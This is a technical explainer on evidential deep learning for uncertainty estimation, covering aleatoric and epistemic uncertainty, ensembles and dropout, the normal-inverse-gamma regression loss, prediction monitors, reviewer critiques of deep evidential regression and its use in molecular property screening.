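# Evidential deep learning for uncertainty estimation and its training difficulties

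## Kinds of uncertainty and what a monitor does with them

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for training a neural network to output each prediction with a measure of how well supported it is. While an ordinary network outputs an answer, an evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible answers and their probabilities. A wider distribution means weaker support. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) defines the family by how the network should behave on unfamiliar inputs, which is to fall back on a uniform prior that favours no answer over any other.

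Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed the idea for classification in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. A few months later, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) published the version that gave the field its name, in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. Amini and colleagues extended it to regression, the prediction of a number, in 2019 and 2020. The method appeals largely because it needs only a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, while older ways of estimating this kind of uncertainty need several networks or many runs of one. A working system can therefore compute the score for every output and pass it to a monitor, a component that accepts the output or flags it for review.

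### Noise and ignorance

A network that uses the route and departure time to predict how long a drive will take usually outputs one number. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between that number and the recorded time. If the network predicts 25 minutes for a trip, the output doesn't indicate whether the prediction is based on ten thousand similar drives or is a wild guess.

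The 25-minute prediction could be wrong for two reasons. Suppose the route crosses a railway, so that times for the same route and hour scatter around 25 minutes with a standard deviation of about 5, depending on whether a train comes. More recorded drives would improve the estimate of this scatter but would not remove it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Now suppose the route uses a bypass that opened last week, and no drive in the training data went that way. Times on the bypass may be perfectly regular, and a few hundred recorded drives would be enough to learn them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same contrast with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person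 might give even odds in both cases, but could find the answer to the second in a dictionary.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the learner has one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second. If the driving network also receives the railway timetable, much of the delay at the crossing is no longer noise. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs.

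An obvious first repair is to add an output. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, use a Gaussian output head, a final layer with two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². The variance passes through the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), which keeps it positive. Training then minimises the negative log probability of the observed time y under that Gaussian, which up to a constant is

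½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A large σ² shrinks the second term, so big errors add less to the loss where the network outputs a large variance. The first term grows with σ², which penalizes outputting a large variance everywhere. For any fixed error, the sum is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. The training data contain many drives on the railway route, so σ therefore settles near 5 minutes there, even though nobody labelled the noise.

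No recorded drive trained the head's σ² for the bypass, so its value there is extrapolated, and the predicted spread could be 2 minutes or 12. If it were 5, a reader of the output could not tell whether that 5 was well measured or arbitrary. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, explain that this kind of training finds one set of weights, while epistemic uncertainty concerns the other sets that would have fitted the data equally well.

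### Asking several networks

The standard way to include those other sets is to train them. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and are trained on the same data in different orders; Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful, but nothing forces them to agree where data are missing. For example, the five means might be 24, 25, 25, 25 and 26 minutes on the railway route and 18, 22, 25, 31 and 44 on the bypass, with σ = 5 from every network on both. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the five σ² plus the variance of the five means, which is 25 + 0.4 on the railway route and 25 + 82 on the bypass. The first term serves as the aleatoric estimate and the second as the epistemic one.

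A variant that needs less computation uses a single network. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, and use the spread of the answers to estimate uncertainty. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Hawaii, then tested them far beyond the range of the data. The ordinary network predicted an absurd value with no sign that it was unreliable. The dropout network's predictions were also absurd, but they varied enough to show that they shouldn't be trusted.

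Ensembles and dropout sampling both multiply the computation. An ensemble of five networks requires five trainings and five runs per prediction. Kendall and Gal used 50 dropout runs on a vision network that otherwise processed an image in 150 milliseconds. This often made it 50 times slower, which would be about 7.5 seconds per image. Gal and Ghahramani had pointed out that the runs can be done in parallel without taking longer, but Kendall and Gal found that GPU memory made this difficult for networks like theirs. They named real-time epistemic uncertainty as an open problem.

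Their paper also has the best-known demonstration that the two estimates behave as defined. They trained a network to estimate depth from photographs, using a quarter, half and all of a set of 400 training images. As the training data increased, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When the fully trained network was tested on indoor photographs from another dataset, its epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and its aleatoric variance barely changed.

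This may not generalise far. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) single out that table as misleading about how a model's uncertainty changes with more data. They also argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for half a dozen different quantities. In particular, the usual aleatoric estimate, computed from a finite dataset, can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports experiments in which aleatoric scores detected inputs unlike the training data about as well as epistemic scores did, and epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric scores did. Kendall and Gal had already seen a hint of this, since networks that modelled only one kind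 of uncertainty ranked pixels in much the same order whichever kind it was.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Its epistemic score tracked prediction errors, while its aleatoric score was nearly identical for right and wrong predictions. The system computes the epistemic score from ensemble variance and the aleatoric score from a learned measure of ambiguity, which may be why the two behaved differently. A score labelled "epistemic" still has to be tested on the task at hand to establish what it responds to.

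### One network, a distribution over distributions

An ensemble of five gives five predicted distributions for one drive. Evidential methods train a single network to output the distribution that those five might have been drawn from. This is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over the parameters of a predictive distribution. On the railway route it should concentrate around a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, and on the bypass it should spread over many means and standard deviations. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales describe the aim as emulating an ensemble in closed form, without sampling. For regression the usual choice is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which has four parameters. Classification is simpler, so the idea is easier to see there.

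A traffic camera might sort vehicles into K = 3 classes: car, bus and lorry. A standard classifier ends in a softmax, which turns the network's outputs into three probabilities that sum to one. Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative and read these as evidence e₁, e₂, e₃, the number of imagined observations in favour of each class. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over triples of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the three α values, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S and the uncertainty is K/S. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls K/S vacuity. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates.

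| Evidence (car, bus, lorry) | S | Class probabilities | Vacuity | Standard deviation of P(car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The top row is a clear picture of a car. The middle row might be a vehicle in fog, where the training data contain many similar images split about equally among the three classes. The bottom row is the output we would want for a horse, which belongs to none of the classes. A softmax classifier could output the same even probabilities for the foggy vehicle and the horse, and only vacuity distinguishes them. Malinin and Gales draw the same cases as shapes on a triangle with a class at each corner: a sharp peak in one corner, a sharp peak in the centre, and a flat sheet.

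Ordinary training does not produce the difference between the last two rows. Multiplying every α by ten leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a loss that depends only on those probabilities leaves S undetermined, as Malinin and Gales observe. To determine S, they also train on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the normal training data, with a flat Dirichlet as the target. Sensoy and colleagues use no such data. Their loss adds the squared error, the variance of the Dirichlet, and a penalty that pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training set.

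One test of evidential deep learning used a handwritten 1, rotated step by step. A standard softmax network classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each time. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. Ulmer and colleagues compared methods on measurements of three species of iris. For a point far from the data and roughly equally distant from all three species, 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout runs still favoured two of the species, while the evidential network output a nearly flat distribution. Both are small demonstrations on easy data. Neither evidential network's training procedure counts how many examples lie near an input, and researchers dispute whether "evidence" is the right term.

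### Score, threshold, action

Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) start their survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, from the problem that a robot has no labels to check its outputs against at run time. A monitor therefore has to use something the system can compute. It computes a score for each output and triggers an action when the score exceeds a threshold. The action may be to hand control to a human operator or to a less capable but safe system, or to switch into a fail-safe mode. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office machine that passes envelopes with doubtful postcodes to a clerk.

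Which uncertainty belongs in the score depends on what counts as a bad output. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) attributes the parts of a classifier's error that better training or a better architecture could remove to epistemic uncertainty, and the remainder to aleatoric uncertainty. A monitor that scores only epistemic uncertainty will accept predictions for the railway route because the network has learned that route thoroughly, but some of them will be off by ten minutes. If the user minds every large error, the score needs both kinds of uncertainty. If the purpose is to find roads where more data should be collected, epistemic uncertainty alone is the better guide.

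Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are bad. It catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 good ones. A reviewer then has 135 flags to check, of which 40, about 30%, are correct. Among the 865 predictions that pass, 10 are bad, so the error rate drops from 5% to a little over 1%. Whether the monitor is good depends on how much effort a review takes, how much harm a miss does, and how common bad predictions are. If only 10 in 1,000 were bad and the monitor kept the same two rates, it would catch 8 and wrongly flag 99, so about one flag in thirteen would be correct.

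Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends on neither the threshold nor the share of bad outputs. It is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The AUROC is convenient for comparing scores but gives little information about performance at any one threshold. The monitor just described, which catches 80% of bad outputs and flags 10% of good ones, could have any AUROC from 0.72 to 0.98.

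Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If a calibrated network gives 90% intervals for the durations of a thousand drives, about 900 of the recorded times should fall inside them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is distinct from accuracy, since accurate predictions can be badly calibrated and inaccurate ones well calibrated. Calibration also differs from ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every uncertainty score by ten changes neither the order of the outputs nor the AUROC, and an engineer who picks the threshold on labelled examples will pick one ten times higher and flag the same outputs. A good ranking is enough for this use, provided the labelled examples resemble the system's later inputs. A threshold tuned on city drives may flag every trip or none on mountain roads. If a monitor reports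 "this prediction has a 5% chance of being bad", the size of the score matters as well as the order, because about 5% of such predictions should turn out bad.

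## The first evidential regression network and its four outputs

A drive time is a number rather than a class, so an evidential network that predicts one needs a distribution over means and variances instead of the Dirichlet. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) chose the normal-inverse-gamma distribution in *Deep Evidential Regression* and trained a network to output its four parameters. Their 2019 draft and the version they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020 have different losses and mostly different experiments. "Deep evidential regression" now usually means the 2020 method.

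### A distribution over means and variances

A Gaussian output head gives one value for the mean μ of the target and one for its variance σ². Amini and colleagues treat both as unknown, and assume that a target y arises in three steps:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

y ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The model first draws a variance σ² from the inverse-gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. It then draws a mean μ near γ, given that variance, and draws the target given both. The mean has variance σ²/ν, the same as an average of ν independent measurements each with variance σ². A large ν therefore puts μ close to γ, as if μ were an average of many measurements.

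The first two steps define the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Its density is

p(μ, σ²) = [β^α √ν / (Γ(α) √(2πσ²))] · (1/σ²)^(α+1) · exp(−[2β + ν(γ − μ)²] / (2σ²)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. Some authors write the same distribution in terms of the precision τ = 1/σ² and call it the normal-gamma distribution. The density is then

p(μ, τ) = [β^α √ν / (Γ(α) √(2π))] · τ^(α−½) · exp(−βτ − ντ(μ − γ)²/2),

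and the four parameters keep their values. The power of τ is α − ½ rather than α + 3/2 because changing the variable from σ² to τ multiplies the density by 1/τ².

Statisticians like this distribution because it is easy to update. If someone's beliefs about μ and σ² follow a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, then after they see n new measurements, their beliefs follow another normal-inverse-gamma distribution, in which ν has grown by n and α by n/2. β grows by half the sum of the squared deviations of the new measurements from their own average, plus a term for the gap between that average and γ. This is why people read ν as the number of observations behind the mean, 2α as the number behind the variance, and 2β as the sum of squared deviations in those observations. *Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning* (2021) calls ν and α "pseudo observations".

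In a Bayesian update the counts come from data, whereas an evidential network computes them from the input, as it does any other output.

### Two uncertainties from four outputs

The network's last layer has four units for each target. The first gives γ directly, since a prediction can be any real number. The other three pass through the softplus function, which makes ν, α and β positive. The network also adds 1 to the softplus output for α, because the average variance under an inverse-gamma distribution, β/(α − 1), is finite only if α is above 1. If all four units output 0, for example, then γ = 0, ν = β = log 2 ≈ 0.69 and α ≈ 1.69.

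The prediction and both uncertainties then follow from standard formulas:

- prediction: E[μ] = γ
- aleatoric uncertainty: E[σ²] = β/(α − 1)
- epistemic uncertainty: Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1))

The aleatoric formula gives the average noise variance, and the epistemic formula gives the variance of the unknown mean. Epistemic uncertainty is aleatoric uncertainty divided by ν, so the network has no separate output for it. If the estimated noise variance doubles and ν stays the same, the epistemic uncertainty also doubles.

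Suppose the driving network predicts the delay at a railway crossing, in minutes, and outputs γ = 2, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8. The predicted delay is 2 minutes. The aleatoric variance is 8/2 = 4, so delays typically scatter by about 2 minutes around their mean. The epistemic variance is 8/(4 × 2) = 1, so the mean itself is uncertain by about 1 minute. These outputs can be read as if the mean had been estimated from 4 observed delays and the variance from 6. For a crossing on an unfamiliar road, we would want a much smaller ν. With ν = 0.2 and the other outputs unchanged, the aleatoric variance is still 4 but the epistemic variance is 20.

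The total variance of the delay is 4 + 1 = 5 in the original example. To get the whole distribution of y, hold σ² fixed for a moment. The target scatters around μ with variance σ², and μ scatters around γ with variance σ²/ν. Both are normal, so y is normal around γ with variance σ²(1 + ν)/ν. Averaging over the inverse-gamma distribution of σ² then gives a density proportional to

[2β(1 + ν) + ν(y − γ)²]^(−(α + ½)).

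This is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its centre is γ, it has 2α degrees of freedom, and its squared scale is β(1 + ν)/(να). The predictive width is the square root of that squared scale.

In the example, the squared scale is 40/12 ≈ 3.33, so the predictive width is about 1.8 minutes, with 6 degrees of freedom. The variance of a Student-t with d degrees of freedom is its squared scale times d/(d − 2), here 3.33 × 6/4 = 5, which matches the sum of the two uncertainties. A 90% interval extends about 3.5 minutes either side of the prediction, slightly less than the 3.7 of a normal distribution with the same variance. A 99% interval extends 6.8 minutes, against 5.8 for the normal, because the Student-t has heavier tails.

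The example has a third kind of uncertainty, about the size of the noise. If α rises to 11 and β to 40, the average variance is still 4 and the total is still 5, but the Student-t now has 22 degrees of freedom and is close to normal. Kelen, Jung and Benczúr point out in *Quantification vs. Reduction* that uncertainty about the variance changes the shape of the prediction but not its total variance. They also report that more uncertainty about the variance lowers the entropy of the predictive distribution, a common measure of spread, and call this result highly counter-intuitive. A monitor that scores entropy would therefore rate the output with α = 3 as slightly more certain than the one with α = 11, although fewer imagined observations support it.

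### The marginal likelihood loss

During training the network sees an input and one recorded target. Amini and colleagues score its four outputs by the probability density that the Student-t gives to that target. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood, because it comes from averaging over every possible μ and σ². (They also call it the "model evidence", which is unrelated to evidence in the sense of a count.) The loss is its negative logarithm:

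L_NLL = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)), with Ω = 2β(1 + ν).

With the outputs from the crossing example, the loss is 1.6 if the recorded delay is exactly 2 minutes, 4.4 if it is 7 and 7.8 if it is 12. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give losses of 1.7, 4.2 and 11.7. The Student-t loss takes the logarithm of a term containing the squared error, so it rises slowly once the error is large. This makes training less sensitive to a few extreme targets, but it may also make training slow, since gradients can shrink when uncertainty is high, as *Improving evidential deep learning via multi-task learning* describes.

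The 2019 draft used a loss based on squared errors, which Amini and colleagues reported at the time was more stable and more accurate than the marginal likelihood. The 2020 paper uses the marginal likelihood throughout.

Neither version of the data-fitting loss trains the network to output little evidence when it has little. The marginal likelihood cannot even determine ν and β separately, because they enter it only through β(1 + ν)/ν. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) bases its critique on this ambiguity. The method therefore needs something else to lower the network's confidence where evidence is scarce.

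### Penalising evidence behind wrong predictions

For classification, Sensoy and colleagues penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a flat Dirichlet. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. A flat distribution over three class probabilities is well defined, so the divergence from it is finite.

The same idea breaks down in regression. Zero evidence means ν = 0 and α = 0, so the mean would have infinite variance and be spread evenly over the whole number line, which is impossible for a probability distribution. The formula for the divergence then contains either Γ(0), which is undefined, or a division by zero, depending on which distribution comes first. Amini and colleagues also tried a target with a tiny amount of evidence ε. The divergence is then defined but grows without limit as ε approaches zero. In their tests, the outcome depended so strongly on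 ε, and so differently from dataset to dataset, that no penalty strength had the effect they wanted.

They also saw a problem in deciding which evidence such a penalty should spare. In classification, the label identifies the correct class, so the penalty can spare the evidence for that class and reduce the rest. In regression, every real number except one is a wrong answer, and there is no separate evidence for each.

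Amini and colleagues therefore wrote a penalty by hand. It multiplies the absolute error by the total evidence:

L_R = |y − γ| (2ν + α).

The network minimises L_NLL + λL_R, where λ weights the penalty L_R. If the prediction in the crossing example is 5 minutes off, the penalty is 5 × (8 + 3) = 55, and with λ = 0.01 it adds 0.55 to a loss of 4.4. If the network had output ν = 20, the penalty would be 5 × 43 = 215 and would add 2.15. The penalty is zero when the prediction is exact, however much evidence the network outputs. Training can lower the penalty by improving the prediction or by reducing the evidence.

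The weights in 2ν + α are hard to justify. If ν observations support the mean and 2α support the variance, the total is ν + 2α, which the 2019 draft used. The 2020 paper instead doubles ν and counts α observations for the variance. Meinert and colleagues consider ν + 2α better motivated. When a reviewer asked why the method adds the counts rather than averaging them, Amini and colleagues answered that λ absorbs any constant factor. λ can absorb the factor between a sum and an average, but not a change in the relative weights. With ν = 20 and α = 3, 2ν + α is 43 and ν + 2α is 26, while with ν = 4 and α = 3 they are 11 and 10.

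λ has a large effect on the result. Amini and colleagues trained networks with several values on a one-dimensional curve and looked at inputs outside the training range. As λ decreased, the epistemic uncertainty on those inputs fell towards zero, so the network was confident where it had seen nothing. As λ increased, the uncertainty became inflated. The aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. They judged 0.01 a good choice for this problem and used 0.1 for a larger one, depth estimation. Researchers still use the combination in much the same form: *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics paper, sets λ to 0.01 by default.

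The effect of λ also depends on the units of the target. If the driving data were in seconds instead of minutes, every error and its penalty would be 60 times larger, while the marginal likelihood loss would shift only by a constant. The same λ would then push evidence down 60 times as hard. Rescaling the targets to a standard spread before training avoids this, and Amini and colleagues did so for their tabular data.

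The size of a monitor's epistemic score on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on a number that an engineer picks. Picking a good number is easy on a toy curve, because the engineer can plot the true curve and see where the network goes wrong. In an application, the engineer usually has no labelled examples from the regions where the network will fail, and good performance on ordinary validation data doesn't show how fast the uncertainty should grow outside that data.

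### The toy curve and the tabular data

The one-dimensional curve is y = x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. Amini and colleagues took it from earlier work on uncertainty, including the deep ensembles paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They trained networks with three hidden layers on inputs between −4 and 4 and tested them between −6 and 6. The curve rises from 64 at x = 4 to 216 at x = 6, so a network that extrapolates badly can be wrong by 100 or more.

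Inside the training range, all the methods captured the noise reasonably well. Outside it, the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty grew with distance, provided that training included the penalty. A monitor needs this behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But the test extends only two units past the data on either side and uses a smooth curve with one input, so it is weak evidence of how the network would behave on images or molecules.

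The next experiment used nine standard tabular datasets, which range from 308 rows on yachts to 45,730 on proteins. Amini and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test data 20 times and trained a new network each time. They compared their results with published results for dropout and for ensembles of five networks. The table shows the negative log likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

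| Dataset | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 ± 0.06 | 2.41 ± 0.25 | 2.35 ± 0.06 |
| Concrete strength | 3.04 ± 0.02 | 3.06 ± 0.18 | 3.01 ± 0.02 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.99 ± 0.02 | 1.38 ± 0.22 | 1.39 ± 0.06 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | −0.95 ± 0.01 | −1.20 ± 0.02 | −1.24 ± 0.01 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 ± 0.01 | −5.63 ± 0.05 | −5.73 ± 0.07 |
| Power plant | 2.80 ± 0.01 | 2.79 ± 0.04 | 2.81 ± 0.07 |
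| Protein structure | 2.89 ± 0.00 | 2.83 ± 0.02 | 2.63 ± 0.00 |
| Wine quality | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Yacht | 1.55 ± 0.03 | 1.18 ± 0.21 | 1.03 ± 0.19 |

Amini and colleagues describe the evidential network as the top performer on all nine datasets, but they count ties as wins. Another method has the lower average on the energy and power plant data, and the evidential range overlaps with the ensemble's on every dataset except robot arm and protein, where the evidential network is clearly better. The ensemble ranges, which come from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, are wide, perhaps because they are standard deviations over the 20 splits rather than standard errors. If so, converting them to standard errors would narrow them by a factor of about 4.5, but only the naval tie would become a win. A fairer summary is that one evidential network roughly matched an ensemble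 of five ordinary ones.

The evidential network took around 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 3 to 4 for the ensemble and dropout, even though Amini and colleagues ran the five ensemble members or dropout samples in parallel. Its accuracy was similar to the ensemble's, while dropout had the smallest average error on six of the nine datasets.

Kelen and colleagues object in general to scoring uncertainty by negative log likelihood, because it rewards both accuracy and calibration, so a method can score better just by making smaller errors. Smaller errors can't explain the protein result, where the evidential network had a better likelihood than dropout despite a larger average error (4.64 against 4.36). Its predicted distributions must have fitted the errors better, possibly because a Student-t can adjust its tails. But the likelihood depends only on the combined distribution of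 the target. A network could get every one of these scores while dividing the total uncertainty wrongly between aleatoric and epistemic, so the table doesn't support the epistemic score by itself.

### Depth from photographs

In their largest experiment, Amini and colleagues estimated depth from single photographs. The data were more than 27,000 pairs of colour images and depth maps of indoor scenes from the NYU Depth v2 collection. They trained a U-Net, a network that outputs a value for each pixel, and gave it four output maps instead of one. At 160 by 128 pixels, a single run of the network produces 20,480 normal-inverse-gamma distributions. No scene appeared in both the training and the test data, and they trained each model three times.

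The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Discarding more of the most uncertain pixels steadily reduced the error on those that remained. A monitor that rejects uncertain pixels relies on that relationship.

The aleatoric estimates also looked sensible. They were high on mirrors and in dark areas, where a photograph contains little information about depth, and they closely matched those from an ordinary Gaussian head.

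The network's main advantages were again its size and speed. It had 7.8 million weights and took 3 milliseconds per image, while an ensemble of five networks had 39 million weights and took 10 milliseconds. Dropout with five samples took 31 milliseconds. The average errors were 0.024 for the evidential network, 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.031 for dropout, but each varied by about 0.03, so they show no real difference in accuracy. Dropout had the best average negative log likelihood, though those ranges also overlapped.

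Amini and colleagues then tested the indoor networks on out-of-distribution inputs, using outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset. They scored each image by its predicted entropy, averaged over the pixels. The evidential network and dropout both separated indoor from outdoor images with an AUROC of 0.99, and the ensemble reached 1.0. This is a good result for an evidential network that saw no outdoor images in training, since some earlier evidential classifiers had needed examples of unfamiliar inputs. But it can't show that one method is better than another, because bedrooms and roads differ so much that all three were almost perfect. A monitor for an indoor robot would more often face a new building or an unusual lamp, which the experiment doesn't cover.

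A final test used adversarial noise, which consists of small changes to an image chosen to cause errors. Amini and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. Larger shifts increased the errors of all methods and also the evidential network's uncertainty. In the example they show, the uncertainty was highest in the parts of the image with the largest errors. They did not present this as a defence against attacks. An attacker who knew that uncertainty was being monitored could look for changes that increase the error while keeping the uncertainty low, which the fast gradient sign method isn't designed to do.

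### The reviewers' doubt

In the public NeurIPS reviews of *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020), one reviewer doubted that the penalty could make uncertainty rise away from the training data, as the experiments seemed to show. The penalty multiplies the error by the evidence, so it acts only on training examples, where the error is known. For a road that no recorded drive used, nothing in the penalty directly trains the network to output a low ν, though the network might carry over low evidence from nearby examples. Some other methods have a structural reason for the rise, such as disagreement among the members of an ensemble, but the reviewer found no such reason here.

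The same reviewer also argued that the penalty lowers the evidence when data are noisy, even if they are plentiful. Thousands of recorded drives on the railway route may give the network all the data it could need, but its prediction is still typically off by about 4 minutes, and the penalty lowers its evidence every time. The reviewer called this "confused evidence" as opposed to a lack of evidence. The penalty also resembles the error term in a Gaussian loss, which measures noise by multiplying the squared error by the precision. If this argument is right, the epistemic score is partly a second measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The reviewer suggested testing this by putting very noisy data in the middle of the training range and checking whether the epistemic uncertainty stays low there.

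Amini and colleagues tested the network on a version of the cubic curve in which the noise increases towards the centre, and reported that it separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For this experiment, however, they replaced the absolute error in the penalty with the standard score, which is the error divided by the predicted spread, so a large error in a noisy region no longer added much to the penalty. The result supports the modified penalty, but it doesn't show that the absolute-error penalty in the 2020 loss keeps noise out of the epistemic score.

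In their reply, they accepted that the penalty captures evidence for a wrong answer rather than missing evidence, and that nothing guarantees high uncertainty far from the data. They defended the method with its experimental results and with similar results for classifiers that also train only on familiar inputs. The reviewer raised the paper's score to 5 but still hesitated to recommend acceptance, writing that the method seemed to work because of a "serendipitous coincidence". Since uncertainty estimates are meant to make systems safer, the reviewer did not want to rely on one that worked for poorly understood reasons.

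Other reviewers were more favourable, and two gave scores of 7 and 8. Their reservations were mostly about the size of the gains. One noted that the method performed about as well as ensembles. Another pointed out that all three methods separated the outdoor images well, and that the speed advantage had been measured only against methods known to be slow. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended acceptance because the approach was simple, had low computational requirements and came with usable code, but also asked for experiments to separate the contribution of the normal-inverse-gamma distribution from that of the penalty.

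The sceptical reviewer closed by asking, among other things, whether the uncertainty estimates would persist after much longer training. More training on the same data should not remove the epistemic score if it reflects how much the network has learned from that data. But if the score depends on how long the network has trained, an engineer who changes the number of training steps may change which outputs the monitor flags. Meinert and colleagues later examined how the outputs develop during training on the cubic curve, and *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites their work as a sign that the method's success is likely an artefact of optimisation.

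Amini and colleagues name two main limitations. Users have to tune λ, and the method lacks a good way to exempt evidence that is not misleading, such as the thousands of drives behind the railway prediction, from the penalty. They also suggest trying other distributions for the variance, since the choice of the inverse-gamma may affect the estimates. In a statement on the paper's wider effects, they warn that people will come to place more trust in a network that reports its own uncertainty, including in its ability to catch dangerous decisions in time. They recommend building in redundant checks.

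## Flagging unreliable predictions in molecular screening

A trained network can predict a property such as solubility or antibiotic activity for thousands of molecules, but laboratories can test far fewer, and often only a small fraction of the predictions turn out to be correct. A monitor that picked out the predictions worth testing would save a lot of laboratory work. Soleimany, Amini and colleagues (2021) built one from evidential regression in *Evidential Deep Learning for Guided Molecular Property Prediction and Discovery*. Three of them had also co-written *Deep Evidential Regression*, so the developers were testing their own method, though on data much closer to practical use than a cubic curve.

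### From a molecule to a score

Their main network is a message passing network that takes a molecule as a graph, with atoms as the nodes and bonds as the links. Each bond has a list of 300 numbers for each direction, and the network repeatedly updates these lists using the lists on neighbouring bonds, so information spreads between nearby parts of the molecule. The network then combines the lists into a single vector for the whole molecule, and the last layer uses that vector to compute γ, ν, α and β for each property. A network that predicts 12 properties therefore has 48 outputs.

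Soleimany and colleagues also added the four outputs to SchNet, a network that takes the atoms' three-dimensional positions as input instead of the bond graph. Apart from a change in how SchNet scales its targets, the evidential networks differ from the ordinary versions only in the last layer and the loss. The loss is the marginal likelihood loss plus the evidence penalty, and the score is the epistemic variance, β/(ν(α − 1)).

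### Error among the most confident predictions

The four smaller datasets have at most 10,000 molecules each. They cover solubility in water (Delaney), solvation energy (FreeSolv), atomization energy (QM7) and lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The two larger ones are QM9, which has 12 computed quantum-mechanical properties of small organic molecules, and a set of docking scores for 50,240 molecules. The docking scores are computer estimates of how well each molecule would bind to the enzyme thymidylate kinase. Soleimany and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

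They then sorted the test molecules by uncertainty and recomputed the error after discarding the most uncertain ones. The table compares the evidential network with an ensemble of five. The errors are root mean squared errors in each dataset's units, except in the last row, which gives mean absolute errors.

| Dataset | Ensemble, all | Ensemble, surest 50% | Ensemble, surest 5% | Evidential, all | Evidential, surest 50% | Evidential, surest 5% |
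|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Solvation energy | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Atomization energy | 112 | 88 | 69 | 115 | 39 | 10 |
| Docking score | 4.47 | 2.12 | 1.79 | 5.60 | 1.55 | 0.42 |
| QM9, bond graph | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| QM9 energy, 3D positions | 0.0204 | 0.0145 | 0.0129 | 0.0298 | 0.0152 | 0.0112 |

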